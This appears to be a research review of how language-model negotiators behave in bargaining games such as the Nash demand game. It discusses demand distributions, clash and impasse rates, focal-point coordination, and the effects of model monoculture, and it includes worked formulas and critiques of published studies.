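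Developers could remove that difficulty by agreeing on a norm before training. In a working draft, Stastny and colleagues expect such full coordination to become unworkable as systems grow more complex, and they call for methods that need only a little communication between developers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind much of this work, also studies safe Pareto improvements, which leave each agent as firm as before but change what happens when firm agents clash, so that both sides lose less.

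## Twenty-five language models in the Nash demand game

Stastny and colleagues built their agents for a few small games and chose the norms themselves. A company that wants an AI negotiator today is more likely to start from a general-purpose language model, and it can learn the model's demands only by testing it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, almost 52,000 times in total. One of the games was the Nash demand game, with 100 tokens to divide.

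### What the models asked for

Most games lasted ten rounds between the same two players, who could both see all the previous rounds. Sixteen models, mostly the cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and simple fixed strategies. Affonso planned five games for each pairing, but the 16 models completed 47,969 of about 54,560 games, so some pairings may have fewer than five. The other nine models, which included the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played only against fixed strategies, once each.

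When the models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pie. The averages were 32% to 41% for Anthropic's models and higher for OpenAI's newest models.

Affonso reports the average demand and how much it varied within a game, but not how often demands were incompatible. The average is a poor substitute, because agents with the same average can clash at different rates. An agent that always asks for 40 never clashes with its copy, while one that asks for 20 half the time and 60 the other half clashes with its copy in a quarter of encounters. Anyone can calculate the missing rates from the round-by-round choices Affonso has published, but they should check the rules in the code first, because the notes on another game contain an error. They describe two players who each request between 11 and 20 dollars and both get their request if the total is 20 or less, which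 cannot be right because the lowest possible total is 22.

The averages suggest the opposite problem, that the models ask for too little. Two agents that each ask for 32 tokens leave 36 unclaimed, and two that each ask for 41 leave 18. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, language models were similarly cautious and accepted most offers.

A low demand can be the best choice. By the earlier calculation, 40 is the best demand against opponents who are equally likely to ask for anything between 40 and 60. It is also the best reply to a program that asks for 60 in every round, and Anthropic's four strongest models played only against programs. Their low demands may therefore be due as much to their opponents as to any general tendency to ask for less.

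### Cooperation scores and new versions

Ten of the 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, measure cooperation. The models' cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that these rates don't show which models demand less, because demands in games between models fell in the same range whatever the models' cooperation rates.

There is little evidence for this. The four models that cooperated about 70% of the time never played against another model, so there are no demands from such games to compare. All four come from Anthropic, whose models made low demands. The two least cooperative models come from OpenAI, whose newest models demanded more. The paper does not report whether the two measures are correlated, so a cooperation score cannot yet replace a measurement of demands.

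Cooperation also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso warns that a company that upgrades its purchasing agent may end up with a very different negotiator.

Neither developer's trend is steady. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger models faced only fixed strategies, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the smaller ones. There is no such series for demands, which may have changed more or less than cooperation did. Newer models have since overtaken all 25, so the study is more useful as a source of methods than as a forecast of what current negotiators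 will demand.

### From separate demands to a clash rate

In the sample prompt that Affonso published, the opponent is just "another player". If the demand game used the same wording, a model's first demand could not depend on whom it faced. The earlier method for solo demand distributions then applies to any two models:

incompatibility rate = sum of P(A asks for x) × P(B asks for y), over all pairs with x + y > 100.

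For example, A asks for 50 in 80% of encounters and 60 in the other 20%. B asks for 40 in half of encounters and 60 in the other half.

| | B asks for 40 (50%) | B asks for 60 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 50 (80%)** | 90 in all: fits (40% of encounters) | 110 in all: clash (40%) |
| **A asks for 60 (20%)** | 100 in all: fits (10%) | 120 in all: clash (10%) |

A and B clash in 50% of encounters. Two copies of A clash whenever at least one asks for 60, which happens 36% of the time. Two copies of B clash only when both ask for 60, which happens 25% of the time. The mixed pair clashes most often, even though two copies of A have the highest average demands (A averages 52 and B averages 50). With other distributions of demands, the mixed pair can clash less often than either pair of copies.

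Very small changes in demands can greatly change how often models clash. If A demanded 51 instead of 50, its average demand would rise by less than one token, but two copies of A would clash every time instead of 36% of the time. A and B would still clash 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to record exact demands. Rounding them to the nearest five or ten could hide most of the risk.

The calculation also makes better use of limited data than counting clashes does. If a pair plays five games and their opening demands never clash, the true rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). But each of the 16 models had 15 opponents, so a full set of games, at five per pair, contains 75 of its opening demands. The evaluator can compare each of these with every opening demand of another model. With 75 demands from each side, the 50% estimate for A and B would have a standard error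 of about 6 percentage points, compared with 22 points from five games.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) predicted people's choices from the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer, such as accept or reject, without having the model generate any text. The same technique could give some models' demand distributions directly, without sampling. It would be harder to use with a model that reasons at length before it names a number, because the number depends on the reasoning.

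### Adding firmness

Suppose A keeps its demand after 80% of clashes and B after 60%. By the earlier formula, their impasse rate is 50% × 80% × 60%, or 24%.

| Pair | Demands clash | Both hold firm after a clash | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 36% | 64% | 23% |
| B and B | 25% | 36% | 9% |
| A and B | 50% | 48% | 24% |

The mixed pair clashes much more often than two copies of A do, but it ends in impasse about equally often, because B backs down more readily.

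The multiplication assumes that an agent is equally firm whatever it has asked for. Suppose that A always keeps a demand of 50 and always drops a demand of 60. Against B, it still keeps its demand after 80% of clashes, and the impasse rate is still 24%. But two copies of A never reach an impasse, because in every clash between them at least one has asked for 60 and gives way. The multiplication would have predicted an impasse rate of 23%. An evaluator who wants to use measured firmness to predict impasse rates for new pairs should therefore record firmness separately for each demand.

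Aggressive instructions don't necessarily make a model firm. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), two models with greedy stances agreed 93.7% of the time in an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Two models with fair stances always agreed.

### Measures of rigidity

Researchers have proposed several measures of how stubbornly a language model negotiates. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed one of these, the Concession-Rigidity Index, in *LLM Rationalis?*. They had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the price of a house against a copy of itself, and compared the results with human results from an earlier study. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept $225,000 or more.

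The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers,

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c),

which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Here a sets how quickly the side concedes and b is half the total distance it moves. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. With T rounds in total, the index is

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T).

A value near 1 means the side made its concessions in a short burst, and a value near 0 means it spread them out. In a five-round negotiation with a = 1, the index is 0.74.

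The formula does not include the distance b, so a seller who suddenly drops the price by $10,000 can get the same score as one who suddenly drops it by $500. A seller who never moves is the firmest negotiator possible, but the index has no meaningful value for that seller because there is no steep part to measure. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe the index as a different quantity, the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its offer.

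The results for negotiations in ordinary language show why this matters:

| | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

The GPT-4.1-mini buyer has an index close to zero, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a sign that it complies too easily. Yet the buyer typically started at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and bought the house for that amount. The seller had a much higher index but gave way. The GPT-4o-mini seller had the highest index of all and also typically sold at the minimum. So the index describes the timing of concessions but doesn't predict who will back down.

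*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, comes closer with an indicator of rigidity. It compares an agent's last two offers and equals 1 if the agent conceded less than a set fraction of the price range. Repeating an offer and demanding more both count as rigid. But the indicator measures only one step at a time. An agent that holds out for nine turns and then accepts the other side's terms counts as rigid on nearly every turn, although its firmness in the sense used here is zero. An agent that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets a 0, because there is no earlier offer to compare it with.

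An evaluator could measure firmness more directly by showing the agent both demands after a clash and letting it choose once between keeping its own and accepting what the other side has left for it. The measure would be how often the agent keeps its own demand. The evaluator should also vary the other side's demand because, as Dutta objected, an agent may accept 40 tokens but refuse 5.

With the data from Affonso's repeated games, one could approximate this test by counting how often a model repeats its demand in the round after a clash. The match is inexact because the first pie is already lost by then, and a model may repeat its demand to influence what the opponent does in later rounds.

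### When separate demands mislead

A solo demand distribution is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in the real encounter, and an agent's demands can change with the game. In the ultimatum game, the Anthropic models Affonso tested offered 40 to 50% of the pie, so they tried to keep 50 to 60%. In the demand game, they asked for only 32 to 41%. An evaluator who used the ultimatum offers to predict clashes in the demand game would greatly overestimate the risk.

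Details of the prompt can matter even more. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models make proposals in the ultimatum game. They varied the amount of money, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or an AI. For a $10 pie, they estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person, so its implied demand rose from about 8% of the pie to about 80%. Several models also became less generous as the pie grew. The smaller Llama model's offer fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase.

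Most models gave nearly the same answer each time a version of the prompt was repeated. Araujo and Uhlig cut the repetitions of each version from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. An evaluator who repeated one prompt a thousand times would therefore get a very precise estimate that might not hold for another version. The evaluator also cannot correct for this with a general rule about wording, because Za, Panos and Cuhel found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families.

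A model's seat can also affect the outcome. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, larger models playing Battle of the Sexes tended to settle on the outcome that favoured one seat, whichever model sat there. That option was also listed first, so its position may explain the result.

More capable models may also have narrower distributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research that found models became more deterministic as their capability increased. Two fully deterministic agents either always clash or never do. The calculation still works, but a developer can't rely on good and bad encounters between the same two agents to average out. The risk then depends almost entirely on which opponent and which prompt the agent meets.

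The calculation also requires the two agents to choose independently, which copies may not do if they know about each other. Strangers may not either, since Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy if they inferred that the other's choices were correlated with their own.

Agents can also learn about each other. In the earlier example, A averages 26 tokens against B but would get 40 every time if it always asked for 40. If A discovered B's habits and made this change, the incompatibility rate would fall from 50% to zero. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) describes agents that learn this way. After each round, the agents see each other's demands and update their estimates of how the opponent reacts. In simulations, they learned to coordinate their demands without exchanging messages.

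Once agents react to each other, an evaluator can't estimate how often they clash by pooling the demands from all rounds. Suppose two agents take turns, so that one asks for 60 whenever the other asks for 40. Each asks for 60 half the time, so the formula predicts a clash in 25% of rounds, but they never clash. If they ask for 60 in the same rounds instead, they clash half the time. The pooled distributions are identical in both cases.

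Affonso's cooperation games show how much models differ in their response to an opponent's moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after the opponent had defected, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1% and 1.0%. A single distribution therefore describes GPT-5 Nano well against any opponent but is nearly useless for Claude Opus 4.6. The round number can also matter. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. If demands also depend on the opponent's earlier moves and the round number, the formula is suitable only for the opening round of each game.

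Shapira and colleagues found a similar difference between first and later rounds when they used language models to predict people. In the first round, models with the usual training on human preferences predicted better than the versions without it. Over whole games of several rounds, the versions without it predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

### How to test the prediction

If two models receive the same prompts in the real encounter as in the solo measurements, and neither learns anything about the other, only sampling error can make the prediction for a single round wrong. Checking the prediction under those conditions would do little more than confirm the evaluator's multiplication. A useful test has to change something that is likely to change in practice, such as the wording, the stakes, the seat or what each model knows about its opponent.

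An evaluator could first record each model's demands and firmness under a range of prompts, without pairing any models. They would then publish predicted incompatibility and impasse rates for every pair, including pairs under prompts not used in the measurements. After publication, the models would play each other in both seats, first with a single demand each and then with one chance to back down. With 100 games per pair, an observed impasse rate near 24% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

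The predictions should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that every pair clashes at the average rate or taking the midpoint of the pair's two self-play rates. For A and B, that midpoint is about 31%, while the correct rate is 50%.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) provides a useful example of how to report such results, although it doesn't test demand games. For eleven environments, it shows how well agents from different language models perform together, alongside the results for exact copies and for different agents from the same model. The researchers estimate uncertainty by leaving out all the results from one random seed at a time and measuring how much the score changes. In a demand game, the evaluator could leave out one prompt wording at a time. The error bars would then reflect the differences between prompts that Araujo and Uhlig found, which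 a thousand repetitions of one prompt would not reveal.

In the closest published work, Za and colleagues studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They used 5 to 10 scenarios to calibrate a prediction of each model's behaviour in held-out scenarios, and it explained about half of the variation on average (R² = 0.51). This is encouraging for forecasting a single model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether two models' demands will be compatible. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that predicts how often language models' demands will clash and then checks the predictions on new pairings.

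## Focal points across language-model families

If two models found the same division obvious, they would hardly ever make incompatible demands, even if different developers had built them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models agree on what is obvious. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 in each city.

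One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Under the instruction "pick", participants choose one. Under "guess", they try to name what a partner chose. Under "coordinate", both partners earn points only if they choose the same option. Neither partner prefers one match to another, so these questions test whether partners share a cue when their interests don't conflict.

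### The coordination index

The coordination index is the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option. Suppose six out of ten choose Saturday night and four choose Friday lunchtime. The index is

(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 47%.

Multiplying this by the number of options (five) gives a normalised index of 2.33. Random choices would give 1 on average, and complete agreement would give 5.

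Aharon and colleagues report the normalised index for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen:

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
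| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed far more often when they had a reason to. The models' answers were already similar under "pick", and asking them to coordinate added little. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". (They write that people also beat the separate families there, but in their own table Llama is ahead.)

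Part of the models' lead under "pick" may come from the design of the test. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. A model that always took the first option would agree with itself whenever the order was the same. With five options, it would score at least 1.63, well above the people's scores, without any sense of what stands out. Two such agents that saw the options in unrelated orders would match only one time in five. (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* guards against this by rotating the options and checking how much the scores change.)

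### What stands out to a model

The models often chose the first option. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they did so almost always, whereas most people chose Florida under "guess" and "coordinate". The models often explained that another language model would probably also choose the first option. That is sensible if both agents see the options in the same order, but two companies' agents may well receive them in different orders.

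On another question, the choices were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 under "coordinate". The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below their 2.8 under "pick". On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list, whereas people favoured 2000 or years with local associations.

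To look for a general pattern, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the options by whether each was unique, central, extreme or the only one lacking some property. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly chose central options, while people's choices varied more. This difference matters in mixed groups. Under "coordinate", people and GPT-oss-120B together scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

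### Why models of one family agree more

Models from one family gave less varied answers than the pooled group, so their index was higher. The pooled index understates how hard it is for models from different families to match, because it includes pairs from the same family. If every model in one family chooses money and every model in another chooses chocolate, each family scores 5 on its own and a pool with equal numbers from both scores about 2.5, even though pairs from different families never match. In the pool of three Llama, two Qwen and two GPT-oss models, about a third of random pairs come from the same family if each model contributes equally. Aharon and colleagues give no separate rate for pairs from different families.

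The evidence on these models' successors has changed quickly. In November 2026, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reported that frontier agents struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in minimal games. They attributed this to a limited understanding of the problem and weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, dated 30 November, notes that this result came from older models such as GPT-5.2. It found that programs written by newer models worked well together across families, including in newly designed layouts of a kitchen game. But partners in that game share one score, so the result may not carry over to cases like the human label experiments, where the two sides preferred different outcomes.

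### More reasoning or a better prompt

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve performance and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first option in the shuffled list anyway.

A prompt about culture worked better. It placed the model in Nottingham or Amsterdam and, under "guess" and "coordinate", described its partner as a person from the same city. Under "coordinate", Qwen's score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. Llama's rose from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. On the question about times of the week, nearly every answer became Saturday night. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or beat people in both cities. Two other prompts, one with an instruction to choose the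 most distinctive option and one with a list of general principles of what stands out, had little effect on the pooled score.

The standard instructions for "guess" and "coordinate" describe the partner as another language model, so the cultural prompt changed both the setting and the partner. It also gave every model the same hint, whereas two developers who have not spoken to each other may give their agents different hints or none. A hint can also mislead a model that reasons too far. With the cultural prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, while people tended to choose 2000.

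### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues added a conflict of interest by using the Bargaining Table, a game from Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer's *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance* (2020). A blue and an orange player each have a square on a 9 × 9 board. Without communicating, each assigns every disc on the board to blue or orange. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and otherwise both lose 20% of it.

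On one board, the discs are worth 12 points in total, and assigning each to the nearer player gives both sides 6. Suppose blue also claims a 3-point disc nearer to orange, and orange claims it too. Each side then scores −0.6 on that disc, so blue ends with 5.4 points and orange with 2.4.

The penalty is small enough to make greed tempting. Claiming a disc is the better choice whenever there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other side will give it up. (If both sides give it up, they have also disagreed and both pay the penalty.)

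Mizrahi and colleagues recorded 41 students playing blue and 52 playing orange on the same ten boards. Nobody saw any results between boards. The discs were worth 104 points in total, and two players who always followed the closeness rule would get 52 each. Aharon and colleagues combined the recorded choices of the orange players with those of GPT-oss playing blue. The table shows average points over the ten boards:

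| Instruction added to the rules | 20B model | Person facing it | Value in dispute | 120B model | Person facing it | Value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 18.8 | 39% | 28.5 | 32.0 | 30% |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 44% | 27.3 | 31.5 | 31% |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 38% | 29.1 | 32.9 | 29% |
| Anticipate the other player | 24.3 | 26.4 | 37% | 28.4 | 33.3 | 29% |
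| Use general principles of what stands out | 26.9 | 9.6 | 46% | 28.7 | 30.2 | 31% |

Each disputed point lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1.4 points (the point itself plus a penalty of 0.2 for each side), so the value in dispute can be calculated from the payoffs. When people played people, blue averaged 23.8 and orange 27.6, which means 36% of the value was in dispute. Percentages calculated this way are upper limits on incompatible claims, since they include discs that both sides gave away.

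With no added instruction, the two models earned the same, but people did much better against the larger one. A developer who looked only at their own agent's earnings would miss this difference. Telling each model to maximise its own payoff barely changed the larger model's results and lowered the smaller model's earnings. More reasoning made little difference here either.

In the blue seat, a simple program that followed the closeness rule earned 31.7 points and the students it faced earned 33.9, with 26% of the value in dispute. Another simple program, which claimed everything, earned 37.5, while the students it faced lost 11.1. A developer who tested only against these students would therefore choose the program that claimed everything, and so would its competitor. If those two programs then faced each other, each would lose 20.8 points.

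Aharon and colleagues compare GPT-oss-120B to a cooperative player, a comparison that fits its play in the blue seat better than in the orange one. As orange, it earned 33.6 points and people earned 27.7, with 29% of the value in dispute. With the closeness rule in that seat, the two sides earned 37.3 and 38.5, with 19% in dispute.

In all these pairings, one side is a recorded person, so the results don't show how often two AI families would clash. When Llama and Qwen played against the recordings with no added instruction, they behaved less cooperatively than GPT-oss and earned slightly more. This suggests that two such models might dispute more discs with each other than with GPT-oss, but payoffs against people can't confirm this. An evaluator could check it without new games by combining one family's blue choices with another's orange choices.

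### Dividing a dollar across eight families

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) paired models from different families directly. In the study, 23 open models from eight families played five-round Nash demand games over one dollar, in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. After every round, each model saw the other's demand and stated reasons.

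In one game to divide a dollar, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium demanded 40 cents and Google's Gemma-3-1B demanded 50. Because ten cents went unclaimed, Phi-3-medium raised its demand to 45. But Gemma-3-1B raised its own to 75, so the demands exceeded a dollar and both got nothing.

Potter and colleagues tested whether models that process text in similar ways bargain better together. They fed the same texts to every model and scored the similarity of their internal activity from 0 to 1. When similarity was measured on encyclopedia text, predicted earnings were about 24% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. With three other sets of texts, the effect per unit of similarity was about half as large. Across the four cooperation games, similarity still predicted success after the researchers controlled for whether two models were copies or came from the same family. Family is only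 a rough guide to similarity, since the least similar pair consisted of two Gemma models.

Potter and colleagues report earnings, not how often demands were incompatible. They also found that similarity between models still mattered after they controlled for the gap between the two demands, and they conclude that similar behaviour does not explain the effect. But the gap does not measure compatibility in this game. Demands of 60 and 60 have no gap but are incompatible, while demands of 60 and 40 differ by 20 and are compatible. Similar models may therefore still earn more because their demands are compatible more often. The round-by-round demands could show whether this is the case.

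### The language of the negotiation

The language in which two agents bargain can also change what they offer and accept. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games between different models, using four older ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In their ultimatum game, the models divided 100 units, sometimes over several turns:

| Language | Average first offer | Accepted |
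|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |

The fall in acceptance was statistically significant for Gujarati and Punjabi but not for Hindi. Lower offers may explain the fall in Punjabi. In Gujarati, the first offers were almost the same as in English, so the difference must come from how models responded or what they proposed later. Sinha and colleagues found similar results when they reworded the instruction or wrote it in the target language.

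The true impasse rates may be lower than the table suggests. The two sides' average payoffs add up to 98 units in English and 94 in Gujarati, which is too high for these acceptance rates if both sides get nothing after a rejection. Some games without a recorded acceptance apparently still paid out, and the impasse rates calculated from the payoffs are about 2% in English and 6% in Gujarati. The English games also lacked the sentence telling the model which language to bargain in, so the conditions differed in more than language.

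The effect depended on the game. When the same models haggled over a price, they agreed in 97% of English games and at least 98% of games in the other languages. Both sides always received the same language instruction, so the study does not show what happens when one developer's agent expects offers typical of English and the other's expects offers typical of Punjabi.

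## Copies of one model against pairs of different models

If a single language model conducted most of the world's negotiations, it would usually face a copy of itself, whereas with many models in use, most negotiations would be between different ones. Reliance on a single model is an extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. Most research on monoculture deals with shared mistakes. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents screen the same applicants. In that example, 69% of each firm's workforce is highly productive if both agents read the CVs, compared with 73% if one reads the CVs and the other reads the letters.

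Similarity is harmful in that example, but in bargaining it can help or harm. So it isn't obvious whether negotiators would make incompatible demands more often if one model were dominant than if many models competed.

### Trying to match and trying to differ

Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models 12 open-ended questions, such as to name any city in the world. The task had three versions. In "picking", any valid answer was acceptable. In "coordination", two participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer, and in "divergence" only if their answers differed. Each person saw one version, while each model answered every question 50 times in all three.

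The agreement rate is the same measure as the coordination index in the previous section:

| | Two people | Two copies of a model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picking** | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| **Coordination** | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| **Divergence** | 4% | 27% | 8% |

(If the last column includes pairs of copies, the rates for different models alone are up to three percentage points lower.)

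Copies of one model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing, and pairs of different models fell in between. Results varied widely between models. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Three of the 16 models matched their copies less often when asked to coordinate than when simply asked to pick.

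The coordination prompt included an instruction to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not. When the researchers added this instruction to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% for the 14 models still available. The incentive to match therefore probably raised agreement by more than the table shows. When asked for a positive number, the models answered "1" about 6% of the time with the picking prompt and 79% of the time with the coordination prompt.

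The models' written reasoning in the divergence task was mostly sensible. They usually reasoned that they should give an obscure answer, but copies often thought of the same one, even though they knew many others. When the researchers asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. They agreed 4% of the time when only one copy followed this procedure and the other did the ordinary divergence task. The improvement therefore came partly from better randomising and partly from making the copies behave differently.

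Temperature controls how random a model's output is. As expected, copies agreed less often in all three tasks at the highest temperature, which made it easier for them to differ but harder to match. The lowest temperature had the opposite effect. Even at these extremes, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

The researchers also gave the models personas based on the age, gender, occupation, race or ethnicity, and education of people in the study. This brought copies closer to human behaviour, though they were still worse than people at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making it easier to differ. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in either task.

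### Why the answer depends on the game

In these tasks, the players' interests never conflict, because matching on Paris gives both players the same reward as matching on Tokyo. A demand game can reward either similarity or difference. Two agents that both ask for 50 tokens do well because they are alike, but an agent that asks for 60 succeeds only with a partner that asks for less.

Suppose each side can claim only 60 or 40, and the two clash when both claim 60. A bold model claims 60 with probability 0.9 and a mild model with probability 0.1. Two copies of the bold model clash 81% of the time, two copies of the mild model 1%, and a mixed pair 9%. In each pair of copies, the two sides make the same claim 82% of the time, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish the pair most likely to clash from the pair least likely to.

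With only these two claims available, a mixed pair never clashes more often than the average of its two self-play rates, which is 41% here, because the product of two probabilities is never larger than the average of their squares. This limit no longer holds if models can also ask for 50. For example, a model that always asks for 50 never clashes with its copy and one that always asks for 60 always does, but the two models always clash with each other.

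Fairness norms can make copies safer than mixed pairs, as they did for the separately trained reinforcement learners. In the earlier example with unequal token values, copies never clash, whether both demand equal tokens or both demand equal money. A mixed pair clashes whenever the equal-tokens model is in seat A, where a token is worth more, which is half the time if seats are assigned at random.

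The effect of a dominant model can then be calculated from market shares. If two agents meet at random and take random seats, the clash rates are:

| Share of agents running the first model | 60 or 40 (first model is bold, second is mild) | Two norms (first model wants equal tokens, second wants equal money) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 0% |
| 90% | 67% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
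| 0% | 1% | 0% |

When the models disagree about what is fair, clashes disappear if either one becomes dominant. In the 60-or-40 game, the effect depends on which model becomes dominant. Two equally common models clash more often than if every negotiator used the milder model, but much less often than if every negotiator used the bolder one.

Adding randomness doesn't always help either. If a higher temperature made both models in the 60-or-40 game claim 60 half the time, every pair would clash in 25% of encounters. Two bold copies would clash much less often than before, but two mild copies would clash more often.

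A dominant model has the practical advantage that its developer can measure most of the risk by pairing copies of it. The same test can be badly misleading when many opponents run other models.

### Which models would people choose?

Market shares may not stay fixed, because companies can switch to a model that earns them more. Researchers can study this with a meta-game, in which the choice of a model is a move. They estimate what each model earns against every other and look for a mix of models from which no user would gain by switching. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this method to language models that divide a set of items, where each side has its own valuation of them.

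For the 60-or-40 game, a user's average earnings in tokens are:

| | Opponent is bold | Opponent is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **User chooses the bold model** | 9.4 | 52.6 |
| **User chooses the mild model** | 36.6 | 41.4 |

Against either model, the other model earns more than a copy would, so neither can take over the market. If 29% of agents run the bold model, both models earn 40 tokens on average and nobody has a reason to switch. The incompatibility rate is then 11%, the same as in the randomised equilibrium of the game with demands of 40 and 60 described at the start.

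With the two fairness norms, users instead converge on a single model, because each norm earns more as it becomes more common. When more than about 44% of agents want equal tokens, the equal-tokens model earns more money on average, so other users switch to it. Below that share, users switch to the equal-money model. Either way, the clashes eventually disappear.

This result assumes that every user sits in both seats equally often. If some companies always sit in seat A and others always in seat B, each group prefers a different norm. Choosing a model then becomes a conflict like the Bach or Stravinsky game, and users cannot settle it simply by following their earnings.

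The calculation also assumes that people can observe how much each model earns against the opponents it actually meets. A company that chooses its model from self-play results would reject the bold model in the 60-or-40 game, even when the market has enough mild models for the bold one to earn more.

### Higher deal rates within a family

Evidence from actual negotiations is mixed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models haggling as buyers and sellers over products such as cameras, drones and shoes. In one camera negotiation, the buyer could pay up to $500, the seller could accept anything above $400, and the seller opened at $550. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times under several market conditions, including a monopoly and a seller with a bad reputation.

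In four of five markets, GPT-4o reached deals more often with opponents from its own GPT series than with models from other series. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached deals more often with opponents from their own series in all five markets. GPT-4o mini was an exception. Oh and colleagues suggest that shared designs or training methods may give models more compatible negotiating styles.

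GPT-4o and the Gemini models each reached more deals with opponents from their own family. This is some evidence that deals depend on which models are paired, because if one family were easier for everyone to deal with, GPT-4o and the Gemini models should all have reached more deals with that family. The evidence is limited, since it comes from two families of models from 2024 or earlier, and one of them includes an exception.

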